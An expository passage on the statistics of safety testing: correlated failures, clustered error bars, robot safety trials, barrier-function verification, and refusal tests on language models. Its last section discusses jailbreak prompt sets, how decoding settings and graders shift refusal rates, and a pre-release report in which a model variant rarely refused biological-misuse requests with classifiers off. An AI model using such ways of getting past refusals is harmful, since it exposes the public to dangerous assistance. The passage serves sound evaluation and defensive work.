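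For independent runs, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size. With ten wordings and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 runs have an effective sample size of 500/5.5, or about 91. The error bars should be √5.5, or about 2.3, times as wide as for 500 independent runs.

If none of the 500 runs failed, putting 91 runs into the zero-failure formula raises the upper bound from 0.6% to 3.2%. This is only an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance, not the chance of seeing no failures. A test with no failures also gives almost no information about *r*, because every result is the same. The tester has to take *r* from other tests in which something failed, or assume the worst case, where *r* is 1, only the 50 requests count, and the bound is 5.8%.

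Paraphrases are still useful for finding a wording that gets past the model's refusals. But a tester who wants a tighter bound on the average gains more from new requests than from new wordings of old ones.

Runs can share more than a request. Zhao mentions conversations with the same user, requests prompted by the same incident, and answers that use the same retrieved documents or cache. Memory can also link runs. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked a model 300 yes/no questions in one continuous session, the accumulated text grew to about 200 kilobytes, and every earlier exchange could affect the next answer. In their main tests, they started a new session for each task. A tester who can't separate runs this way should at least record what they shared, so that someone can correct for it later.

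### Error bars for clustered results

Testers can compute wider error bars without choosing a value for *r* by using clustered standard errors. Evan Miller of Anthropic brought this method into language-model testing with *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which treats an evaluation as an experiment on a sample of questions. Miller recommends the method whenever questions come in related groups. The tester subtracts the overall failure rate from each result, adds up the differences within each group, and squares each group's sum. The tester then adds the squares, takes the square root of the total, and divides by the number of runs to get the standard error.

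If ten of the 500 prompts fail, the failure rate is 2% and the ordinary standard error is 0.63 percentage points. If the ten failures fall on ten different requests, the clustered standard error is 0.57 points. If they are the ten wordings of a single request, the remainders no longer cancel out, and the clustered standard error rises to 1.98 points, which is √10 times the ordinary figure. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors in real evaluations can be more than three times the ordinary ones.

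Sam Bowyer and colleagues warned in 2025 that such error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which requires many independent units. In the example, the clustered 95% interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, so it extends below zero, as the Wald interval does. Counting each request as one unit gives a more believable result. One of the 50 requests failed, which gives an exact interval of 0.05% to 10.6%.

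Later work has mostly made these methods easier to use or combined them with Bayesian models. *evalci* adapts decades-old statistical routines to accept the results of a language-model test directly, with repeated answers grouped by question. HiBayES, a Bayesian framework from 2025, bases the estimate for each group of tasks partly on results from similar groups. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that neither Miller nor HiBayES models the operational profile explicitly. Both assume that the dataset represents real use, so even a correct clustered interval can be around the wrong average.

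### A thousand machines on the same day

Shared causes also matter once a system is in use. Suppose there are two fleets of 1,000 machines each. In the first, each machine fails independently on 0.1% of days. In the second, all 1,000 machines fail together on 0.1% of days and work perfectly on the rest.

| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per machine per day | 0.1% | 0.1% |
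| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation of daily failures | 1 | about 32 |
| Machines that fail on the worst day in ten years | typically 6 | almost certainly all 1,000 |

The owner of one machine could not tell from its record which fleet it belonged to, but the difference matters greatly to whoever has to keep the service running. A repair crew that can handle ten machines a day would be overwhelmed about once in 285,000 years by the first fleet and about once in three years by the second.

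The second fleet can also produce a misleadingly good record. It has a 69% chance of going a year without a failure, which would give its operator 365,000 failure-free machine-days. If the operator treats these as independent, the 95% upper bound on the daily failure probability is about 0.0008%, roughly 1/120 of the true value. Only the 365 days are independent, and counting those gives a bound of 0.8%, which is above the true value.

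Most real systems fall between the two fleets. Engineers often describe redundant equipment with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting every copy at once. If two backup pumps each fail on 0.1% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. With a beta factor of 10%, they fail together on about one demand in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

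In a fleet of 1,000 machines, a beta factor of 10% means that all the machines stop at once about every 27 years. The correlation between any two machines is also about 0.1. In a fleet this large, that gives a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101, so the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is about ten times what it would be if the machines failed independently. For copies of an AI model, the shared cause can be a fault in the model's weights, a bad update, or a jailbreak prompt that spreads from user to user.

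### Why separately built systems fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether systems built by different teams avoid shared failures. This was the experiment with 27 program versions that Butler and Finelli later cited. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote the programs from one specification without consulting each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

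Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers did not need to copy from one another for this to happen. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input *x*. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

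average of θ(*x*)² = *p*² + variance of θ(*x*).

If failures were independent across random inputs, two programs would both fail with probability *p*², where *p* is the average failure probability. They fail together more often than that unless every input is equally hard, which is the only case where the variance is zero. For example, if two independently developed models each fail on 0.01% of the easy prompts and 4% of the hard ones, both fail on 0.016% of prompts in a mix of 90% easy and 10% hard. Squaring their average failure probability of 0.41% gives only 0.0017%, so joint failures are almost ten times as common as independence would suggest.

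Developers of language models share much more than a specification, including large parts of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models using data from two benchmark leaderboards, Hugging Face (349 models) and HELM (71 models), and a résumé-rating task (20 models). For each pair of models on a leaderboard, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

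Two Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed, which is easy to explain because one is a version of the other with vision added. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Those questions made up about 22% of all the HELM questions. More accurate models were also more correlated, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. Better models may therefore fail less often but still provide less protection against one another's errors than their individual scores suggest.

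Two models can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 problems out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. If the models failed independently and had the same error rate, each would have to be wrong about 89% of the time to produce that many joint failures. The models also tended to make the same mistake. On half of the 160 problems, roughly 60% or more of them chose the same wrong option. If they had chosen at random among nine wrong options, the most common choice would have drawn about 23% of them.

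Majority voting is less reliable when models make the same mistakes. Fifteen models that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a correct majority on 99.6% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 real models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average and could outvote the ones that were right. The same problem affects a safety system in which one language model checks another. Multiplying their failure probabilities will probably overstate the protection, and a test that measures how often both fail on the same input avoids this error.

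### From a probability to a number of failures

If a system runs *N* times with failure probability *p*, the expected number of failures is *Np*. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

which is close to 1 − *e*^(−*Np*) when *p* is small. The table applies both formulas to a system that fails once in a million runs, and adds the extreme case in which all *N* runs fail together or not at all.

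| Runs | Expected failures, independent or shared | At least one failure, if independent | At least one failure, if all runs fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.0001% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 0.0001% |

The expected number of failures is the same with any correlation, because averages add up whether or not the runs are independent. The chance of at least one failure depends on the correlation, and ranges from *p*, when all runs fail together, to at most *Np*. The upper limit is useful in planning because it requires no assumption about shared causes. A company that wants at most a 1% chance of any failure in a billion runs can be sure of it if *p* is no higher than one in 100 billion. Showing by testing that *p* is this low would take about 300 billion independent runs without a failure.

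A low chance of any failure is not reassuring if it comes from correlation, because many runs would then fail together. In the last column of the table, almost always none of the ten million runs fail, but otherwise all of them do. Neither outcome is close to the expected number of failures, which is 10. To prepare for the bad outcome, an operator needs to know how many runs a single cause could affect.

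Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect, because all future runs share the same unknown value. After 500 safe runs, the Bayesian chance that the next 500 are all safe was about 50%. Using the average estimate of *p*, 1/502, in the formula for independent runs would give only 37%, because that ignores the possibility that *p* is far below its average, which would make 500 more safe runs likely. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this mistake by averaging the chance of *n* successes over all plausible values of *p*, instead of averaging *p* first.

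### When every answer has to be right

A model can score high on single answers and still rarely get a whole series of them right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark of 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture with no steam rising from them. The wrong answers are usually harmless, but the same arithmetic applies to unsafe ones.

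The prompts form 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as a seed question with three variations in wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. The strictest score, family pass⁴, requires a model to answer all four variants correctly on repeated attempts. The most lenient, family pass@4, credits a success among several attempts.

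The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% on the lenient score. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. According to Faisal, the best of them was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so even the most consistent model solved a noticeable share of families only some of the time.

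Wrong answers tended to occur in the same families, so the pass rate fell less than it would have if errors were independent. To pass a family, a model has to answer correctly on all four attempts at each of four variants, or 16 times. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the model would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. If it got each family either entirely right or entirely wrong, it would pass 97%. The observed 85.8% lies between these and is about what five independent answers per family would produce. Because errors cluster, the test provides less information than the number of answers suggests, but more families are free of errors.

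Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports two of the main kinds of perception error. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. A single weakness can affect many prompts, so even separate families may not be fully independent. The benchmark's confidence intervals do allow for correlation within a family. To compute them, Kelly and colleagues drew whole families at random from the 136, with replacement, recalculated the score, and repeated this 10,000 times.

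Rojas also points out that an agent with a single-try score of 96% to 98% can fail most tasks that have many steps. If every step must succeed and the steps fail independently, an agent scoring 96% fails most tasks of 17 or more steps, and one scoring 98% fails most tasks of 35 or more. These thresholds would change if failures were correlated, because an agent whose failures are concentrated in certain tasks completes more tasks than one with the same score whose failures are spread evenly.

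None of these scores measures how often a model fails in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd to a person. Both rules favour questions that models are more likely to get wrong. Converting the scores into a failure rate for a particular group of users would require knowing how often those users ask each kind of question, including the easy ones that the selection removed.

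## Robot trials in simulation and on hardware

Researchers usually measure the safety of a learned robot controller by simulating it many times. They draw start states from some region, run the controller from each for a fixed number of steps, and count the runs that never enter a set of unsafe states, such as positions inside an obstacle. Papers on robot control usually call the percentage of these safe runs the safety rate.

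*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) applies this measure to MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car learns as it drives. Each run lasts 4,000 steps, and a single unsafe step makes the whole run unsafe. Adding a shield, a component that overrides dangerous actions, raised the number of safe runs from 9 of 30 to all 30. Two learning algorithms gave the same counts.

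Thirty runs are enough to show that the shield helps. The exact 95% interval for the safe rate is 15% to 49% without the shield (9 safe runs in 30) and 88% to 100% with it (30 in 30). But 30 safe runs only put the failure probability below 9.5%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Counting the 120,000 safe steps would give a far lower figure, but it would wrongly treat the steps within a run as independent, when they depend heavily on one another. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 with the other, and changes of that size could easily be chance.

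The choice of test region can determine the result. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) compared two learned safety filters, one with a fixed safety margin and one with a margin calibrated on data. A simulated point robot followed paths of increasing radius. With 910 training samples, the fixed-margin filter kept the robot safe up to a radius of 1.1 and the calibrated one up to 2.7. Both filters would have scored 100% in a test that stopped at 1.1.

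For a simulated wheeled vehicle, they report safety rates from 100 trajectories.

| Safety filter | 1,000 training samples | 5,000 training samples | 10,000 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Calibrated margin | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

A hundred runs scored safe or unsafe can only produce whole percentages, so these figures must average several batches or use some other score. The table gives no error bars or horizon. If each figure comes from 100 runs, the filters differ by less than one run at 10,000 training samples and by about eight runs at 1,000.

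*BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of the safety rate over three random seeds of 32 episodes each. The mean rates range from 84.38% (81 of 96 episodes safe) to 100%. When all three batches score 100%, the standard deviation is zero, but 96 safe episodes are still compatible with a failure probability of up to 3.1%.

Readers also need to know the baseline for a safety rate. In the case studies of *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), the controller without a safety filter broke the safety rules in 82% of trials with a simulated F1Tenth racing car. The researchers had deliberately left the controller's cost function unoptimized to produce more violations. That makes a filter's effect easier to see, but a filter's improvement over this controller doesn't predict its improvement over a well-tuned one.

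### Every state in a set, or most sampled runs

Many of these safety filters use a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the robot's state that is zero or positive inside a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. The filter changes the planned action as little as possible while making sure that

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − *γ*) · *h*(current state),

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *γ* = 0.1 and a starting value of 1, *h* is at least 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. It can keep shrinking, but it never becomes negative, so the robot never leaves the set.

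This only works if every state in the set has an available action that satisfies the rule. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 3 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 metres to stop. If *h* is the distance to the wall, *h* is still positive at one metre, although no action can prevent a collision. Subtracting the stopping distance gives *h* = 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, which puts this state outside the set. Such formulas are hard to find for complicated robots, so researchers train a neural network to represent *h*, and the network may be wrong in places.

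A valid barrier supports a claim about every state in the set for unlimited time, whereas a safety rate covers only most runs from a stated distribution, up to a stated horizon. The gap can be large when the state has many dimensions. A dangerous region that is a tenth as wide as the set in each of six dimensions fills only a millionth of its volume. Ten thousand uniformly sampled start states would all miss it 99% of the time. If the robot's actual start states are also uniform, the region causes one failure in a million runs. But if someone moves the charging station into that region and the robot starts its runs there, every run may fail.

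The set may leave out many safe states. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained barriers for a simulated drone that has to avoid a tree trunk. Without their proposed extra training term, the barriers' sets covered between 84% and 92% of the states outside the trunk. The guarantee does not apply to a drone that starts in one of the remaining states, although some of those states may be safe.

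### Faults that sampled checks miss

A small example shows how a sampled check can approve a faulty barrier. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, consider a system with two state variables, of which the control *u* acts directly only on the first:

*x*₁ changes at the rate *x*₁ + *u*,

*x*₂ changes at the rate −*x*₁ + 5*x*₂.

The proposed barrier is *b* = 1 − |*x*₁| − |*x*₂|, which a network with four neurons can represent. The set where *b* ≥ 0 is a diamond with corners one unit from the centre. A tester could sample points on the edges and check whether some control keeps *b* from falling there. Every sampled point would pass, because the check can fail only at a corner, and a random point on an edge has zero probability of being a corner.

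The fault is at the top corner, where *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1. Just to the right of the corner, the control has to push left with a strength of about 5, and just to the left of the corner, it has to push right equally hard. At the corner, *x*₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever the control does, so the system leaves the diamond. An exact verifier finds this fault because it also checks the places where the network's flat pieces meet.

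Simulated runs would have exposed the fault almost at once. From any point in the diamond with *x*₂ above 1/5, *x*₂ keeps rising under every possible control, and from any point with *x*₂ below −1/5 it keeps falling, so the run leaves the diamond. These two regions make up 64% of the diamond's area, so the chance that ten runs from uniformly sampled starting points would all stay inside is at most about 4 in 100,000. Passing a check on sampled states can't replace passing a test that runs the system from sampled states, or vice versa.

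Trained networks often fail exact checks. *SEEV* trained barriers for a two-dimensional and an eight-dimensional system. After each round of training, it tested whether the network correctly sorted a sample of states into safe and unsafe, and ran the exact verifier only if it did. Training produced a barrier that passed in 12 of 24 attempts when the verifier's counterexamples were added to the training data, but in only one of 24 when they were not. These counts do not separate networks that failed the sample check from those that passed it and then failed the exact one. For the eight-dimensional system, verifying a network with two layers of 16 neurons took 11.8 seconds, while three older methods did not finish within three hours.

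*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that can prove a barrier invalid as well as valid. It refuted 7 of 24 trained barriers, for systems with two to six dimensions. The quickest refutation took 205 seconds, for a two-dimensional system and a network with 128 neurons. The slowest took 8.6 hours, for a six-dimensional system and a network with two layers of only 12 neurons. On all seven, the 2023 method either crashed or returned no verdict.

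If a barrier is refuted, the proposed set leaves out some start states, includes some unsafe states, or fails to keep the system inside it. The system may still be safe for reasons that this barrier doesn't capture, in which case sampled runs with no violations would accurately reflect its safety.

### What a proof leaves to the trials

These proofs assume that the equations of motion are correct. In the 2023 paper's drone example, the drone flies at a constant speed of 1 and the controller changes only its direction, so the state consists of two position coordinates and an angle. The equations include no wind, no delay between sensing and steering, and no error in the measured position, so a proof about them does not cover a real drone that a gust has pushed sideways. A trial with the real drone includes these effects and any others the engineers didn't think of, but only under the conditions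 that occurred during the trial.

The controller also has to obey the barrier. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues describe a case in which the barrier was valid but the drone's ordinary controller was not safe. At one state near the edge of the set, *b* was 0.0033, and the ordinary controller would have made *b* fall at a rate of 1.30. A filter could have chosen a different action there. *BarrierFormer* uses a barrier to guide training but runs no filter during use, which makes the controller faster. The evidence for its safety is therefore the sampled episodes.

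Proofs and trials can support each other. If a proof rules out collisions in the model, a collision in a trial must come from something the model leaves out, such as a slow motor or an error in the software that applies the filter. Engineers then have far fewer possible causes to check than they would with an unverified controller.

### Scenario and conformal bounds

When a network is too large for an exact verifier, researchers can sample states and make a statement with two probabilities. Suppose a tester draws *N* states and computes a score at each, positive if the barrier rule is violated there and negative if the rule holds with room to spare. The tester takes the highest score as a threshold. How many other states could lie above it? If more than a share *ε* of all states did, all *N* samples must have missed them, and the chance of that is at most

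(1 − *ε*)ᴺ.

With 59 samples and *ε* = 5%, this is 4.8%. The calculation is the same as for the zero-failure bound, with "above the threshold" in place of "failed".

The first probability, *ε*, is the share of states that may lie above the threshold. The second, usually written *β*, is the chance that the sample was misleading and the true share is higher than *ε*. In the example, *β* is 4.8%.

Conformal prediction, the method used in *CPED-NCBFs*, also allows a lower threshold that some of the samples exceed. Setting aside the two highest scores raises the number of samples needed from 59 to 124, just as allowing two failures does in a pass-fail test. Scenario optimization applies when engineers use the samples to choose the design. For convex problems, tuning *d* parameters requires as many samples as allowing *d* − 1 failures. An engineer who tunes three parameters until every sampled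 state passes therefore also needs 124 samples for the same 5% limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

Both probabilities depend on the distribution the tester sampled from. *ε* is a share of that distribution, and *β* is the chance of an unlucky draw from it. MS and colleagues sampled densely near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which is sensible for finding errors. But a vehicle in use does not visit states in those proportions, so if 1% of the samples are errors, the error rate along its route could be much higher or lower.

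A bound on states is also weaker than a bound on runs. If 0.1% of states violate the rule and a run passes through 1,000 states, the run would have a 63% chance of at least one violation if the states were independent. But states within a run are not independent, and the actual chance may be lower if the violations cluster in places the controller avoids, or higher if they cluster in places it visits on every run. Testers can avoid this problem by treating each run as one sample. They sample start states, record how close each run comes to an obstacle, and calculate the bound from those distances. The bound then applies to future runs with the same distribution of start states and the same horizon.

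The guarantee in *CPED-NCBFs* covers three sets of states, with a separate sample for each. The paper gives a confidence of 1 − *β* for all three together, but the condition in its theorem ensures that confidence only for each set separately. If each sample has a 5% chance of being misleading, at least one of the three will be misleading about 14% of the time. The training procedure also changes the network after calculating the margins, so the final network needs a new sample before the guarantee applies to it.

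*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) defines its distribution unusually explicitly. It certifies learned controllers for a navigation task whose start state comes from 256 fixed random seeds, each equally likely. The certified event ends when the robot reaches its goal, so a collision one second later would not count. In an earlier study, the robot had to reach its goal before incurring any safety cost, and the researchers could not certify even a 50% probability of this.

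### Twelve policies and 10,000 episodes each

GS and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson bound in an acceptance test for policies from outside vendors, and they tried the test on three simulated tasks. A four-legged robot had to run without going too fast, and a car and a simpler point robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. For each task they trained four policies, two with the standard learning algorithms PPO and TRPO, which optimize only the task reward, and two with "Lagrangian" versions of these algorithms, which also penalize unsafe behaviour. Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes without added noise. The test required evidence that the failure probability was at most 5%, and only two of the twelve policies passed.

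| Task and policy | Missed the task | Broke the safety limit | Either | Upper bound on either | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | Fail |
| Four-legged robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Car, PPO | 0.00% | 19.52% | 19.52% | 20.44% | Fail |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |

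A robot can have a high task success rate and a very poor safety record, so reporting only success can be misleading. The four-legged robot trained with TRPO completed its task in 98.5% of episodes but broke the safety limit in nearly all of them.

With 10,000 episodes, the upper bounds in this test were less than one percentage point above the raw failure rates. The difference changed only one verdict, for the car trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. Its raw failure rate of 4.60% was below the limit, but its bound of 5.10% was above it. The bound was that high partly because the researchers planned to test each policy under nine combinations of noise and divided the permitted 10% error among them. If they had planned to test only the noise-free condition, the 90% bound would have been about 4.9%, and the car would have passed.

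The definition of safety mattered much more. In these tasks, unsafe behaviour adds to a running cost, and an episode broke the limit only if its total exceeded 100, although the Lagrangian policies had trained with a limit of 25. When GS and colleagues exposed the TRPO-Lagrangian car to small disturbances, the same driving behaviour gave an average upper bound of 46.4% with a limit of 25, 5.2% with a limit of 100, and 1.9% with a limit of 1,000.

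Showing with 90% confidence that the failure probability in a single condition is at most 5% takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with 100. The last case takes so many because its raw failure rate, 4.4%, is close to 5%. If the 10% chance of error has to cover nine conditions together, each condition needs 88 episodes even with no failures. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while the early results look promising, but the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound does not account for this optional stopping.

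Each policy came from a single training run with one random seed. The 10,000 episodes therefore measure that policy's performance very precisely, but they provide little evidence about how another policy trained with the same algorithm would perform. This is enough for a buyer who receives one finished policy, but a researcher who wants to recommend the algorithm needs evidence about its other policies, which more episodes with the same policy can't provide.

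### Trials on real robots

A simulator can run thousands of episodes overnight, but on a real robot someone usually has to put the objects back after every trial. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) gives 10 and 50 as examples of feasible numbers of trials. Nine successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate from 55% to 99.7%. With 45 successes in 50, the range is 78% to 97%.

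Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 90%, a test with 50 trials of each has only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 200 trials of each.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) used similar numbers. It tested whether training one model on many manipulation tasks gives better results than training a separate model for each. The researchers typically ran each policy 50 times per task on real robots and 200 times in simulation. The real trials were in random order, and the people running them did not know which policy was in control. Otherwise, someone hoping for a certain result might unknowingly place a cup where the favoured policy could reach it more easily. The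 researchers found that the broadly trained models were more successful and needed less data to learn new tasks.

Snyder and colleagues offer a test that reduces the number of trials needed to compare two policies. It is applied after each new result, and researchers can stop once the evidence is strong enough, without raising the chance of a false conclusion. An obvious difference might take a dozen trials, while a close comparison runs to a preset maximum. In their experiments, the method needed up to about a third fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

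Much of the current advice on reporting comes from Kress-Gazit and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*. They complained that papers often gave a success rate without saying how many trials were run, how the scene was arranged or what counted as success. They asked researchers to state these conditions, add other measures of performance, analyse the results statistically and describe how the robot failed. In a small test, a description of the failures can be more useful than the rate, because the rate does not show how serious the failures were.

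These three works are mainly about how well robots do their tasks. Measuring safety takes far more trials because violations should be rare. After fifty trials without a violation, the violation probability could still be as high as 5.8%. To distinguish a policy that causes a violation in 1% of trials from one that does so in 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 trials of each. At two minutes per trial, including the reset, this would take more than 150 hours of uninterrupted work.

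A safety rate also depends on how emergency stops are counted. Suppose an operator halts three of 50 trials because the arm seems about to hit something, and the other 47 finish safely. Leaving out the halted trials gives a safety rate of 100%, and counting them as failures gives 94%. Without the stops, the rate could have fallen in between, since the arm might have hit something in only some of those three trials. Readers can't tell which figure they have without knowing how the halted trials were counted.

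### From the simulator to the real robot

It would be convenient to combine a million simulated runs with a few dozen real ones. For rare violations this helps less than one might hope. Let *p*ₛ be the failure probability in simulation, and let *c* be the probability that a real run fails when the simulated run from the same start does not. Then the failure probability on the real robot is at most

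*p*ₛ + *c*.

A million simulated runs without a failure can make the first term tiny, but only real runs can measure *c*. After 50 pairs without a mismatch, *c* could still be as high as 5.8%, the same bound the 50 real trials give on their own. To lower this bound, engineers need more real trials or a good argument that the simulator includes every important cause of failure.

Simulation helps more with task success, where failures are common. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time both in simulation and on the robot, and the two disagree on 10% of starts, equally often in each direction. Researchers can estimate the simulated success rate from many simulated runs and use the real trials only to measure the average difference between real and simulated outcomes from the same starts. The variance per real trial then falls from 0.16 to 0.10, so they need about 37% fewer real trials for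 the same precision.

Testers can also add disturbances to the simulator to find out which differences from reality matter. When GS and colleagues added random noise to the point robot's actions, equal to 10% of their range, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy still failed in about 3% of episodes. With noise of 5% of the range in its sensor readings, it failed in 39%. An engineer who wants to use this policy should therefore worry about the sensors before the motors. The TRPO-Lagrangian car was also unreliable when its actions took effect a few steps late. Real errors may follow other patterns, though. For example, a misaligned camera is wrong in the same direction at every step, which independent random noise does not imitate.

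A controller's own actions can also lead it into unfamiliar states. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (November 2026) adds a learned barrier to a robot-arm planner that works in a compressed representation of the arm's state. The planner succeeded on 75.6% of tasks with a fixed obstacle and 83.8% of tasks with an obstacle in one of several positions. With obstacles placed at random, the barrier could not bring the arm back from the unsafe states it reached. The training movements did not account for obstacles, so the data contained no examples of recovering from an unsafe state. More trials with the fixed obstacle would have narrowed the error bars around 75.6% without revealing this weakness.

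## Refusal tests on language models

Testing a language model requires no physical reset between runs, so testers can collect thousands of answers in an hour. Having too few runs is therefore rarely the main weakness of a refusal rate. The weakness is more often in the choice of prompts, the settings used to generate the answers, or the labelling.

Testers may write harmful prompts themselves, take them from public collections, or have another model generate them. The prompts may ask outright for something harmful, or they may be jailbreaks, which are built to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. Developers also change their prompt sets over time. OpenAI has a standard set and a harder "challenge" set, which it created to measure further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes new, harder safeguard tests. A refusal rate can therefore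 fall from one model to the next because the prompts became harder, even if the newer model is safer.

A language model's answer to a prompt depends on the decoding settings. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution. A token with score *z* has a probability proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature, so lowering *T* from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between any two tokens. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and the odds of refusal are 99 to 1 at temperature 1. At 0.5 they are 9,801 to 1. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so it always refuses. A greedy test would record a perfect result on a prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in a hundred at temperature 1. Greedy decoding can also make a model look worse. If the model has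 a 49% chance of refusing at temperature 1, it never refuses under greedy decoding.

Most testers use another language model to label the answers. The grader for StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests, gives each answer a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the testers choose the score at which an answer counts as harmful. OpenAI's grader checks whether an answer is unsafe under the company's policy, not whether the model refused. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) describes someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a show or building explosives. A model trained to be as helpful as possible within safety limits might answer part of the question. A grader that looks for refusals would fail that answer, though one that looks for unsafe content might pass it.

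### Figures for current models

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. The precision of the newer figure depends on the number of prompts. If it came from 183 refusals in 200 independent prompts, the exact 95% interval would run from 86.7% to 95.0%, and with 1,830 refusals in 2,000 it would run from 90.2% to 92.7%. With either number of prompts, the improvement is far too large to be chance. But every prompt in these tests is an attempt to get past the model's refusals, so 8.5% is not the failure rate for ordinary questions about computer security. OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate programs that detect misuse, which may stop some requests the model does not refuse.

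Such extra layers can change the refusal rate greatly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several configurations of the same underlying model. In one test of biological misuse, an early variant rarely refused requests when the system-level classifiers were switched off, while every variant with full production safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. The refusal rate of "GPT-6.2 Astra" on this test could therefore have been close to 0% or exactly 100%, depending on the configuration and when it was tested. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI also adjusted the model's refusal boundaries after its resistance to jailbreaks got worse.

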